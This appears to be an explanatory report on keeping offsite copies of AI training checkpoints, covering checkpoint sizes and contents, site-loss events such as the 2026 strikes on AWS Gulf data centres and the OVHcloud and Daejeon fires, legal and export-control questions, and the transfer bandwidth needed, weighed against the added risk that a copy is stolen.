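# Copying AI training checkpoints offsite, and the theft risk of each extra copy

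## What is in a training checkpoint, and why keep a copy at another site?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors (accelerators, mostly GPUs) weeks or months. At intervals, the training software saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the run complete enough for training to resume from it after an interruption. For the largest models, a checkpoint takes up many terabytes. Developers usually store checkpoints in or beside the computing cluster, where saving and reloading are quick. An offsite copy is kept at a second site, far enough away that one event is unlikely to destroy both copies. It protects the run against a fire, a military strike or an intruder who deletes everything at the first site, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the model from.

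The core of a checkpoint is the model's weights, also called parameters: the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them, and knows how the model is laid out, can run it. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the software passes a batch of data through the model and computes a gradient $g$ for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed. An algorithm called the optimizer then decides how far to move the weight. Most large language models use Adam or a close relative of it, which keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

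$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $\eta$ the learning rate (the general step size), $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ constants slightly below 1, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula omits a correction that matters only in the first steps. The averages $m$ and $v$ are part of the optimizer state. A finished model doesn't need them, but a training run that restarts without them has no record of the direction each weight was moving or how noisy its gradients were. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), omitting them can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

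The rest of the checkpoint is a small amount of bookkeeping data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises a checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters. Besides the large arrays, it holds step and token counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generators, the configuration and a manifest of the data. Together these take up less than 0.04 GiB of the 1,863 GiB checkpoint. They still matter, because the learning rate usually follows a schedule tied to the step count, and a run restarted without the data position would repeat or skip some text.

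A restart from a complete checkpoint can be almost exact. *SOLAR* (2026) reports experiments on models of up to a billion parameters, including one that deliberately raised the learning rate eightfold and then rolled the run back. The rollback restored the weights, optimizer state, schedule, random state and data position. The run then used the same data samples as an undisturbed run and matched it to within 3 parts in 10 million.

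A checkpoint normally contains neither the training data, which its manifest only points to, nor the program code. Tao and colleagues' software can load a checkpoint onto a cluster that divides the model differently among its processors, as a replacement cluster probably would. The names, shapes and order of the arrays must still match what the code is written to load, and their paper reports no measurements of a restore onto a different layout. An offsite copy without the matching code and data would preserve the model, but the training run could not resume from it.

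### How large a checkpoint is

The usual estimate is 14 bytes per parameter. It comes from mixed-precision training, in which the heavy arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers for speed while the slow accumulation of small changes uses 32-bit numbers. The second format is necessary because a 16-bit number is coarse: in bfloat16, the common variety, an update smaller than about one part in 500 of the weight rounds away to nothing. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a paper on fault tolerance, add up the pieces:

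| Saved for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Full-precision copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

Training software generally counts the full-precision copy of the weights as part of the optimizer state, which then makes up 12 of the 14 bytes per parameter. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that agree fairly well with this. A 13-billion-parameter model had 25 GB of 16-bit weights, 148 GB of optimizer state and about 80 MB of everything else.

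Some systems save less than 14 bytes per parameter. Tao and colleagues' checkpoint takes 12, because their software rebuilds the 16-bit weights from the full-precision copy on loading. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a model whose resumable checkpoint is 923 GB and whose 16-bit weights, exported for use, are about 225 GB. That ratio is roughly four to one, while the 14-byte rule would give seven to one. The rule is a starting estimate, so a developer planning transfers should measure its own files.

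A thief needs only the working weights to run the model, and these make up a seventh of a checkpoint that stores 14 bytes per parameter. Removing them from the offsite copy would not protect the model, because the optimizer state includes a full-precision copy of the weights, and rounding that copy to 16 bits restores the working weights. A developer could send only the working weights offsite and accept a rough restart. That would cut the volume by six sevenths, but a thief could still run the model from that copy, as from any copy that allows training to resume.

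MLPerf Storage, a storage benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides public reference sizes for checkpoints. Its checkpoint test imitates Meta's Llama 3 models at three sizes and adds a larger, extrapolated one. Wilson and De Salvador's *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* lists the checkpoints as 105 GB for the model labelled 8B, 912 GB for 70B, 5.29 TB for 405B and 18 TB for 1T (B for billion parameters, T for trillion). At 14 bytes per parameter, the labelled model sizes would give 112 GB, 980 GB, 5.67 TB and 14 TB.

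Most of the difference is a matter of units. The first three published sizes fit the rule if "GB" means GiB, the binary unit of 1,073,741,824 bytes, which is 7.4 per cent larger than a decimal gigabyte, and "TB" means a thousand of those. The labels are also rounded, and the fourth is rounded a long way. The dimensions that Wilson and De Salvador list allow a proper count:

| Label | Parameters, counted from the dimensions | 14 bytes each, in GB | The same in GiB | Published size |
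|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8.03 billion | 112 | 105 | 105 GB |
| 70B | 69.9 billion | 978 | 911 | 912 GB |
| 405B | 405.8 billion | 5,682 | 5,292 | 5.29 TB |
| 1T | 1,183 billion | 16,564 | 15,427 | 18 TB |

The "1T" model has about 1.18 trillion parameters. Each of its 128 layers has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The model has a width of 25,872 and 192 attention heads that share 32 sets of keys and values, so the attention matrices in each layer hold 1.56 billion parameters. Three feed-forward matrices of 25,872 by 98,304 hold another 7.63 billion, which brings the total for all 128 layers to 1,177 billion. *Running LLM Checkpointing Benchmark using DLIO* (Zheng, 2025) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, so the tables that convert between words and numbers add 6.6 billion.

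Its checkpoint should then be 16.6 decimal terabytes, and the published 18 TB is too high in either unit. MLCommons gives 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state, and both figures fit if TB here means thousands of GiB. Results from the benchmark's 2026 round are consistent with this. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* lists the model as 1.25T and reports a write of 17.74 seconds at 877.52 GiB per second, or about 15,570 GiB.

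The 18 TB figure may be left over from an older version of the test. Zheng, who wrote up the workload before its release, listed 17 TB. The formula reproduces that figure if every attention head has its own keys and values, which raises the parameter count to 1.33 trillion and the checkpoint size to 17,289 GiB, or 18.6 decimal terabytes.

Adding machines splits a checkpoint into more pieces but does not make it smaller, as Mazzie (2026) points out in *Take a Break*. The popular mixture-of-experts design does not shrink it either. Each word passes through only a small part of the model, but the checkpoint must include every part. The largest model that Tao and colleagues ran, in a short capacity test, uses 58 billion of its 2.38 trillion parameters per word. At their figure of 12 bytes per parameter, its checkpoint would be about 28.6 TB.

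### Routine failure and site loss

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware breaks. The accelerators in a large run work in sync, so one failed component stalls them all. During 54 days of training Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them because of unexpected failures. Mazzie, an engineer at the memory and storage maker Micron, projects 50 to 60 failures a day for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

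Copies inside the cluster handle these failures, but a copy helps only if it lies outside whatever has failed. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps recent changes in the memory of the same machine, which is enough after a software crash. A neighbouring machine holds a duplicate in case the first one fails. It is in the same rack because rack failures are rare and traffic between racks is slow. The system writes full checkpoints less often, to separate networked storage that survives the loss of a whole rack. *FlashNext-RL* makes a similar trade-off at a smaller scale. It writes its full checkpoint to the training machine's own disk in about 70 seconds, but the checkpoint is lost if the machine is replaced.

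The largest failure that Han and colleagues plan for is the loss of a rack. Their "remote" storage is a separate system from the training machines, but it may well be in the same building. Site loss means that all the data at one site becomes unrecoverable, including the copies in the machine's own memory, in its neighbour's memory and in networked storage. Keeping more copies at the same site doesn't protect against this. Someone with administrative control of all the storage could cause the same loss as a fire by deleting the data.

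Local checkpoints are also saved far too often to copy every one offsite. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators should save a checkpoint every minute and a half, which for the largest benchmark model means more than 14 petabytes a day. Losing a site is so much rarer than a GPU failure that copying all of this data offsite would add little protection. Operators therefore copy only occasional checkpoints offsite, and two measures from ordinary disaster planning describe how good that selection is.

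The recovery point is the age of the newest usable offsite copy when the site is lost, and so the amount of training progress lost. Age is measured from when the training software takes the snapshot, not from when the copy arrives. A copy is not usable if it is still in transit, if any piece is missing, or if its decryption key was destroyed with the site. The recovery time is the time from site loss until training runs again elsewhere.

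Suppose a run on 16,000 accelerators, roughly the number Meta used for Llama 3, loses its site three days after taking the newest usable offsite checkpoint. The recovery point is three days, so the developer must repeat 1.15 million accelerator-hours of work. If finding another cluster, loading the checkpoint and restarting takes 40 days (the recovery time), the run ends up 43 days behind on equally fast hardware. Daily copies would save at most a couple of those days, so frequent copying shortens the delay only slightly for a developer with no spare cluster. Without any offsite copy, though, the developer would have to repeat the entire run, which after 54 days on the same cluster amounts to 20.7 million accelerator-hours.

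### Why another copy is also a risk

A developer that loses a training run will notice, at the latest, when someone tries to restart it. The loss is limited because the developer can train again from the beginning. Retraining takes computing time and causes a delay that may hurt the developer competitively. For a large run, these losses add up to a great deal of money, but the developer can estimate them in advance and, with enough money and hardware, absorb them.

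The harm from theft has no such limit. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of it. A developer that does find out cannot recall the weights. Whoever holds them can duplicate them, pass them on, remove safeguards through further training and keep using them for as long as the model is useful. A thief who takes the full checkpoint also gets the optimizer state and can continue the training run from where the developer left off.

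Keeping a copy at a second site can make losing the run much less likely, because every usable copy would have to be lost. But it can also make theft of the secret more likely, because a thief needs to read only one copy. How much the theft risk rises depends on how a thief could reach the extra copy and what protects it.

How much this conflict matters depends on the developer and the stage of training. A developer that intends to publish its weights, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its Olmo models, loses little if someone steals them early, so it can copy them freely. A checkpoint from the first week of a long run is of little use to a thief and would take only a week to recreate. As training proceeds, checkpoints become more useful to a thief and take longer to recreate. Once a newer copy has arrived safely, an old one is of little further use for recovery, but a thief could still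 use the model in it.

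## What destroys a whole site's data, and how far away must a copy be?

An offsite copy is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the training site. Until recently, most of the evidence came from fires and floods. A larger case came in 2026, when a war caused a major cloud provider to lose data in two countries at once.

### The AWS losses in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres set apart from the other zones. AWS assumes that a fire or power failure will disable only one zone at a time, so customers who spread their data over several zones expect to keep it.

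Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host US bases. AWS's first notices, preserved in Sentivel's copy of its status feed, *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, described a "localized power issue" in one Bahrain zone. AWS first expected repairs to take many hours, then at least a day. On 2 March it disclosed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another had come down near a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired.

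AWS first recommended the other Bahrain zones to customers who needed replacement machines. Later on 2 March, it suggested that customers consider backing up their data outside the region if they could. Customers who had only moved to a neighbouring zone were still exposed, because a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

The time available for moving data out may have been shorter than those dates suggest. MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on AWS, kept a dated log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On 26 March it reported that the databases in Bahrain could no longer be modified. By 1 April they had stopped working, and customers could neither move them nor restore them from backup. That left customers a little over three weeks from the first strike to move their data. In the UAE, the strikes had also impaired the backup function for databases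 held only in that region, so some customers could no longer make a copy.

On 30 April AWS was still predicting recovery within several months, but the attacks continued. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reported on 30 July that satellite images supported Iran's claim of a new strike on Amazon's data centres. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* describes a cruise-missile strike on the Bahrain site months after the first attack.

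AWS announced the final losses in two updates, which *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates to 15 September. AWS could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region, where it had "exhausted every option". It also could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones, and it was still working on the other two. AWS said that most customers had set up again elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. It did not say how much data was lost, and none of these accounts mentions an AI training run.

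For customers of the Bahrain region, this was a site loss, even though the site had several separate facilities. AWS took more than six months to go from saying "many hours" to saying "unable to restore", so a developer in that position would have to decide whether to restart from an offsite copy long before knowing whether the newer local checkpoints still existed.

### Why three zones were not enough

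The zones of an AWS region all lie within 100 km of one another, according to Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. AWS places them close together for speed. Many cloud services confirm a save only after more than one zone has stored the data, so wider spacing would slow every such save. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 km through optical fibre and back.

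That spacing works for accidents but offers little protection against a military campaign, because by most published estimates Iran's long-range attack drones can fly well over 1,000 km. AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone).

Using two regions might not have helped either. Abu Dhabi and Bahrain's capital, Manama, are more than 400 km apart, yet the strikes damaged AWS facilities in both countries within days. A customer with its main data in the worst-hit UAE zone and its only backup in Bahrain would have lost both unless it had moved one in time.

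Moving the data to another cloud company in the Gulf would have left it exposed to the same attacker. CBS News' *Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East* reported that in March an Iranian news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of American technology companies under a caption about new targets. The list named Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Oracle. Later that month the Corps itself listed 18 companies, including the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). As recently as 30 November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to attack US-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026).

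An offsite checkpoint does not need the closeness that exposed these zones, because the training run can continue while the copy travels. The signal delay hardly matters, since a round trip over 10,000 km of fibre takes only about a tenth of a second. A developer can therefore put the copy on another continent, which a bank cannot do with a live payments database because people are waiting for each save to finish.

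### Two fires, and where the backups were

War is a rare cause of site loss. Fire is more common, and two recent fires show that an organisation can have plenty of storage and still lack backups.

On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed SBG2, one of four data centres on the Strasbourg campus of the French cloud company OVHcloud. It also destroyed four of the twelve rooms in the neighbouring SBG1. The other two did not burn, but the whole campus lost power. The internet-monitoring company Netcraft counted 3.6 million websites that went offline. Many came back from backups or from machines in the surviving buildings. Facepunch Studios, which makes the video game *Rust*, lost 25 servers and could not recover their data.

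Some customers who had paid for backups still lost everything. One of them, France Bati Courtage, sued, and in January 2023 the commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to compensate it because OVHcloud had kept the backups in the same place as the server they were meant to protect. The contract had promised a backup "physically isolated" from the server. That can mean a separate machine, room or city, and the customer learned only after the fire where its backups had been. A developer that rents backup storage for checkpoints should therefore get the street address, or at least a written guarantee that the backups are on a different campus.

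The second fire began on 26 September 2025 at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out. The centre shut down 647 government systems, a count officials later raised to 709, and the fire destroyed 96 of them. Many of the systems had backups elsewhere, and the government gradually restored them.

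G-Drive, a shared file store, had no external backup, and the fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of documents it held for about 125,000 civil servants. The government said the system's large capacity and low performance had ruled out making one. An AI developer could easily accumulate as much data by keeping every checkpoint of a long training run, since 858 TB equals about 52 checkpoints of the largest model in the MLPerf benchmark, at 16.6 TB each. But the developer would need only a recent checkpoint offsite, whereas G-Drive's files were all different and would all have needed copying.

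The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told its staff to keep all work files on G-Drive and none on their own computers. This rule reduced the number of places from which a file could leak, but it also meant that no other copy existed. An AI developer that keeps its weights in only one building to prevent theft could likewise lose every copy in a single disaster.

Protecting a backup from the two fires required less distance than protecting it from the Gulf strikes. A backup in another part of Strasbourg or Daejeon would have survived, but one in a neighbouring building on the same campus might not have, as the damage to SBG1 shows.

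### What makes a second site independent

A second copy protects only against events that would not destroy both copies. If each of two sites has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its data in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 1 in 10,000. Distance helps because many causes of loss are local, but distant sites can still share other causes.

| What both sites share | Event that could cost both copies | How to separate them |
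|---|---|---|
| Building or campus | Fire, flood, water from firefighting | A different campus |
| Fault line, river basin or coast | Earthquake, flood, storm | Usually hundreds of kilometres |
| Reach of one military campaign | Drone and missile strikes | A site outside the theatre of war |
| Operator | Faulty deletion, bankruptcy, a legal dispute | A second company, or the developer's own storage |
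| Administrator accounts | Deletion by an intruder or insider | Separate accounts held by different people |
| Place on an attacker's target list | Coordinated attacks, physical or digital | A site with no visible link to the developer |

A blackout stops machines but seldom erases what is on their disks. On 28 April 2025 the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day, and data centres there either ran on generators or waited for power to return. Sharing a grid therefore mainly lengthens recovery time, since two sites can both keep their copies of a checkpoint and still be unable to restart the run. The copies themselves could be lost if the failure also disables cooling or fire protection, or if a war targets both the grid and the data centres.

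After the attacks of 11 September 2001, banks discovered that some of their backup offices depended on the same part of New York as their main ones. In a 2002 draft, the Federal Reserve and other American financial regulators raised the possibility of a minimum separation of 200 to 300 miles. In their final paper, in April 2003, they set no minimum, but said that a backup site should not depend on the same transport, telecommunications, water and electricity as the main site, and that it should remain usable if nobody could reach the main site or its staff. The same test works for checkpoints, except that the copy should also not share accounts, operators or enemies with the original.

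If the only people who can open the vault or decrypt the copy work at the training site, an attack that kills or displaces them could make an intact copy useless.

Separating the accounts matters as much as separating the buildings, because an attacker may have both drones and hackers. A copy in Oregon is beyond the range of an Iranian drone, but an intruder with the right password could delete it from anywhere. In the same week that Iran's target list appeared, the American medical-equipment maker Stryker disclosed a cyberattack that had disrupted its network worldwide, CBS News reported. A hacking group linked to Iran claimed responsibility, although a former head of the US cybersecurity agency called the group's ties to the state "blurry".

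A checkpoint copy is easier to keep off an attacker's target list than a training cluster. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" that anyone can find on Google Maps. A large cluster needs a power connection and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A 16.6 TB checkpoint fits on one large hard disk, and a vault holding a few such disks can sit in an ordinary building under another name. But the copy is also easier to steal, because a hidden vault cannot have conspicuous guards and a disk is easy to carry away.

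The Emirati government seems to be drawing a similar lesson about distance for computing hardware. It is considering a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to EnterpriseAM, which cites Reuters. Spreading out the sites would force an attacker to use more weapons. But they would all be within range of the same drones, so a developer training there would still need a copy outside the Gulf.

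A copy on another campus a few kilometres away will usually survive a fire at the main site. For earthquakes and storms, the distance needed depends on local geography, but a few hundred kilometres is a reasonable starting point. For a regional war, the copy should be outside the region. No distance on Earth is enough against a major power with intercontinental missiles, so a developer would have to rely on secrecy, hardened storage or having more copies than the attacker can find.

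### Would surviving copies defeat sabotage?

Some strategists expect governments to attack AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would sabotage a rival's project if it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and the threat of sabotage would restrain everyone. The methods they discuss range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that such attacks are too unreliable to deter anyone the way nuclear weapons do.

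Offsite copies affect one part of this dispute, which is how long an attack would delay its victim. A surviving copy would almost defeat an attack that only deletes data and leaves the hardware intact. If such an attack came 90 days into a training run, a developer with a day-old offsite copy would lose one day of training instead of all 90, plus the time needed to clean and reload its machines.

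A copy helps much less if the attacker destroys the cluster. Suppose a replacement takes 180 days to find or build. The project would end up 181 days behind with a day-old copy and 270 days behind without one, so the copy removes a third of the delay. A developer with a second cluster already running could recover far sooner, but mostly because of the spare hardware. The critics' doubts about sabotage are therefore more convincing for attacks on data than for attacks on computing capacity, which is scarce and slow to replace.

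If an intruder slowly and covertly corrupts a training run, each new offsite copy will contain the corruption, so the developer needs a copy made before the tampering began.

Copies could also change what an attacker chooses to do. A government that knows its rival has good backups gains little from deleting files. It could leave the project alone, attack the hardware, which is more violent and harder to deny, or look for the copies. Spies who found a copy could steal the model from it, and they might prefer to do that before destroying it.

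### Copies in another country

For a developer in a small or threatened country, the safest place for a copy may be abroad. The host government can then search the building, seize the disks or order the operator to cooperate, and the developer would have to contest this in a foreign court. The operator's home country may also have a claim to the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them. A French developer that rents space from an American cloud company in Ireland therefore has to consider Irish, EU and American law. Encryption limits what any of these governments can read, as long as the developer keeps the keys elsewhere.

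The country where the data is held may also object to its leaving. The Gulf states require organisations to keep sensitive data within their borders, which can make it harder to move the data to safety in a crisis, according to *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on the American magazine *Responsible Statecraft*. In the article, Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs proposes that these states keep copies of important data outside the Middle East but retain legal control over them. Such arrangements take time to negotiate, and the customers in Bahrain had about three weeks, so a developer needs permission before a war starts.

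For American developers, the main legal question is export control. US law can treat sending controlled technology abroad as an export even if the sender owns the vault that receives it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers most of these controls, published the AI Diffusion Framework. This rule contained the first US control written specifically for model weights, 4E091, which applied to unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Exporting their weights would have required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries.

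That control never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. At the end of 2025 BIS had still not published the formal repeal, so the entry remained in the regulations but was not enforced. The newer rules that EnterpriseAM describes, from July 2026, let G42 and American companies operating in the UAE obtain advanced AI chips without export licences. Those rules cover hardware and do not settle how export controls treat weights. A developer should check the current text of 4E091 before its first transfer, because BIS could resume enforcing the entry if it is still in the regulations. Separate prohibitions on dealing with sanctioned parties, and on supporting certain weapons and military-intelligence work, apply in any case.

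Encrypted backups have an exemption of their own. Under section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if four conditions hold:

- the data are encrypted from end to end, so that nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can read them;
- the encryption meets a US government standard or an equally effective one;
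- the sender does not deliberately store the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- no third party, including the storage company, has the means to decrypt them.

On its face, this exemption covers a foreign vault that holds only encrypted checkpoints while the keys stay in the United States. But giving a person abroad the key needs the same authorisation as giving that person the data, and decrypting the checkpoint on a foreign cluster to resume training would need it too. If 4E091 or a successor were in force, a developer whose recovery plan relied on such a cluster might have to wait for a licence, which would delay recovery. It could avoid this delay by bringing the encrypted copy back to the United States or by obtaining the licence in advance.

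Estonia feared that a cyberattack or an invasion could cut it off from its own records, so in June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to create what both governments call a data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of essential state databases, including its land and population registers, on its own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. The agreement protects the premises much like those of an ordinary embassy, which no contract with a storage company could do. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure.

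The site is about 1,600 km from Tallinn, on a different grid and under a different administration. It would survive a fire in Tallinn, a local blackout or an occupation of Estonia. A war between Russia and NATO could still affect both locations, since Estonia and the host country are both members. The site's legal protection also depends on a treaty between two states, which a private AI developer cannot sign. The developer's government would have to negotiate the treaty and probably run the vault, and would then have physical custody of a copy of the model.

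## How often can a checkpoint be copied offsite, and how often is it worth it?

A checkpoint starts in the accelerators' memory. The training software copies it to the host machines' ordinary memory, then to storage in the same building. From there it goes over a long-distance link to the offsite vault. Training waits for the first copy at most. The later copies can run in the background, so the distance to the vault does not slow the run.

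### From accelerator memory to local storage

All the pieces of a checkpoint must come from the same training step, so the weights must not change while the software is reading them. The simplest method is to pause training, write everything to storage and then resume. MLCommons suggests keeping these pauses to 5 per cent of training time. At that limit, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators that saves every 9.3 minutes can pause for 28 seconds per save. A cluster of 100,000, which has to save every minute and a half, can pause for only 4.4 seconds.

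Fast storage can meet the 28-second limit. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), a US government supercomputing centre, tested its Aurora machine on the MLPerf workload. According to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, an eighth of the servers in one of Aurora's storage systems could save the 405B model in under 10 seconds. But the fastest system in StorageReview's report took almost 18 seconds to save the largest benchmark model, four times the limit for the 100,000-accelerator cluster. At that scale, a developer has to write checkpoints while training continues.

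Maurya and colleagues explain how a checkpoint can be copied to the host machines while training continues. Each training step begins with a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. The weights and optimizer state change only in the short update at the end, so the software can copy them during the two passes. Training waits only if the copy is unfinished when the update is due. The copy interferes little with the accelerators' exchange of results because it uses a different connection. If 1,024 accelerators share the largest MLPerf checkpoint, each holds about 16 GB. At 25 GB per second, a typical speed for the connection to the host, the copy takes about two thirds of a second, or longer if several accelerators share one connection.

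In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters, run on up to 256 GPUs, Maurya and colleagues' software shortened total training time by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 compared with earlier checkpointing software.

Production clusters seem to work similarly. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. His data suggest that operators save often to disks inside the training machines and copy those checkpoints to shared storage less often. In one run, of a model that he estimated from its checkpoints to have roughly 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and took 3.6 minutes to write. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells such storage, but that interest is unlikely to explain his conclusion that most developers need only modest storage speeds.

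The copy in shared storage is the obvious one to send offsite. Reading it at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 12.5 GB per second, would hardly slow training. That rate is about 2 or 3 per cent of the 400 to 600 GB per second that ALCF reports for another of Aurora's storage systems.

### TierCheck: frequent differences nearby, full copies less often

TierCheck, a system by Han and colleagues, saves two kinds of data at different rates. Its three tiers are the training machine's memory, a neighbouring machine's memory and remote storage.

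After every training step, TierCheck saves a compact record of the gradients rather than the difference between two checkpoints. The optimizer can recompute the update from these gradients. For large arrays, TierCheck keeps only about the largest 1 per cent of the gradient values, and for small arrays it rounds every value to 8 bits. These records go to the two memory tiers first and to remote storage later.

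TierCheck also saved a full checkpoint every 50 steps in the tests. It sends each full checkpoint to the neighbouring machine in chunks of at most 256 MiB, spread over many training steps, while another process uploads it to remote storage. If the neighbour's copy is still incomplete when the next full checkpoint is due, training pauses until the copy is complete.

Each machine uploads its pieces of the checkpoint to remote storage and then writes a completion marker. When all the markers are there, a coordinating process labels the checkpoint as committed. Recovery ignores any checkpoint without that label, and TierCheck deletes an older checkpoint only after a newer one is committed. An offsite vault needs the same rule, and room for two full checkpoints while the new one replaces the old.

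Han and colleagues tested TierCheck on four machines with 16 GPUs in total and on models of up to 40 billion parameters. Saving a record after every step made training steps on the 40-billion-parameter models 10.7 to 15.1 per cent longer than without checkpoints. Three other systems slowed training considerably more. When the researchers capped the slowdown at 3.5 per cent, TierCheck could save every 5 steps and the other systems every 11 to 22.

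Recovery of a 20-billion-parameter model took 9 to 10 seconds after a software crash, about 18 seconds after the loss of a machine, and 24 to 26 seconds after the loss of a rack. Replaying 100 steps from saved gradients took 16.6 seconds, while retraining them took 239 seconds. The replay is approximate because TierCheck discards most of the gradient values. In a test on a 124-million-parameter model with a crash about every 3,000 steps, the model's error stayed close to that of an uninterrupted run. Because that model was so small, the test is weak evidence that large models tolerate the approximation.

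In the rack test, the researchers cut off all four machines at once and recovered from remote storage on a 400 Gb/s network attached to the cluster. After losing a site, a developer would have to load the checkpoint from a vault in another region, usually over a slower link.

TierCheck's gradient records would also be a poor choice for a daily copy to such a vault, because a full checkpoint is far smaller. For a model with 20 billion parameters, recording 1 per cent of the gradient values means storing 200 million numbers per step. Each takes 2 bytes, plus 4 bytes for its position, for a total of 1.2 GB. At the test's pace of 2.4 seconds per step, the records add up to 43 TB a day, whereas one full checkpoint is about 245 GB. Gradient records are good for recovering the last few minutes of work.

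### How long the offsite transfer takes

The transfer time is the size of the checkpoint divided by the usable bandwidth:

$$t = \frac{8S}{R}$$

Here $S$ is the size in bytes and $R$ is the usable rate in bits per second. The table gives transfer times for the MLPerf checkpoints at full line rate, using sizes calculated from the models' dimensions in decimal units. It also includes the 18 TB figure that Wilson and De Salvador list for the largest model.

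| Checkpoint | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 112 GB | 15 minutes | 90 seconds | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 70B, 978 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 78 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 405B, 5.68 TB | 12.6 hours | 76 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 1T, 16.6 TB | 36.8 hours | 3.7 hours | 22 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 1T as published, 18 TB | 40 hours | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |

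These times are also the shortest intervals between copies that each link can sustain, because copies that start faster than they finish form a queue. Copying the largest checkpoint (18 TB) once a day needs a steady 1.7 Gb/s, more than a 1 Gb/s link can carry, and copying it every hour needs 40 Gb/s. The 800-billion-parameter run in Lockwood's data produced about 11.2 TB every 40 minutes, at 14 bytes per parameter. A 100 Gb/s link could have carried every checkpoint that reached shared storage, using 37 Gb/s on average.

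By contrast, sending every local checkpoint from a 100,000-accelerator cluster would take more than 1,300 Gb/s.

### Why long links deliver less than their line rate

A sender on the internet normally keeps a copy of sent data until the receiver confirms its arrival, and pauses when too much is unconfirmed. On a 100 Gb/s link with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a sender at full speed transmits 1.25 GB before the first confirmation comes back. If the software allows only 6 MB of unconfirmed data, one connection gets at most 0.48 Gb/s, however fast the link is. Larger buffers or many parallel connections solve this. In *Reexamining Paradigms of End-to-End Data Movement*, Fang, Stitt and colleagues (2025) found that transfers using default Linux settings lost much of their speed as the simulated delay grew, while those using tuned settings lost far less.

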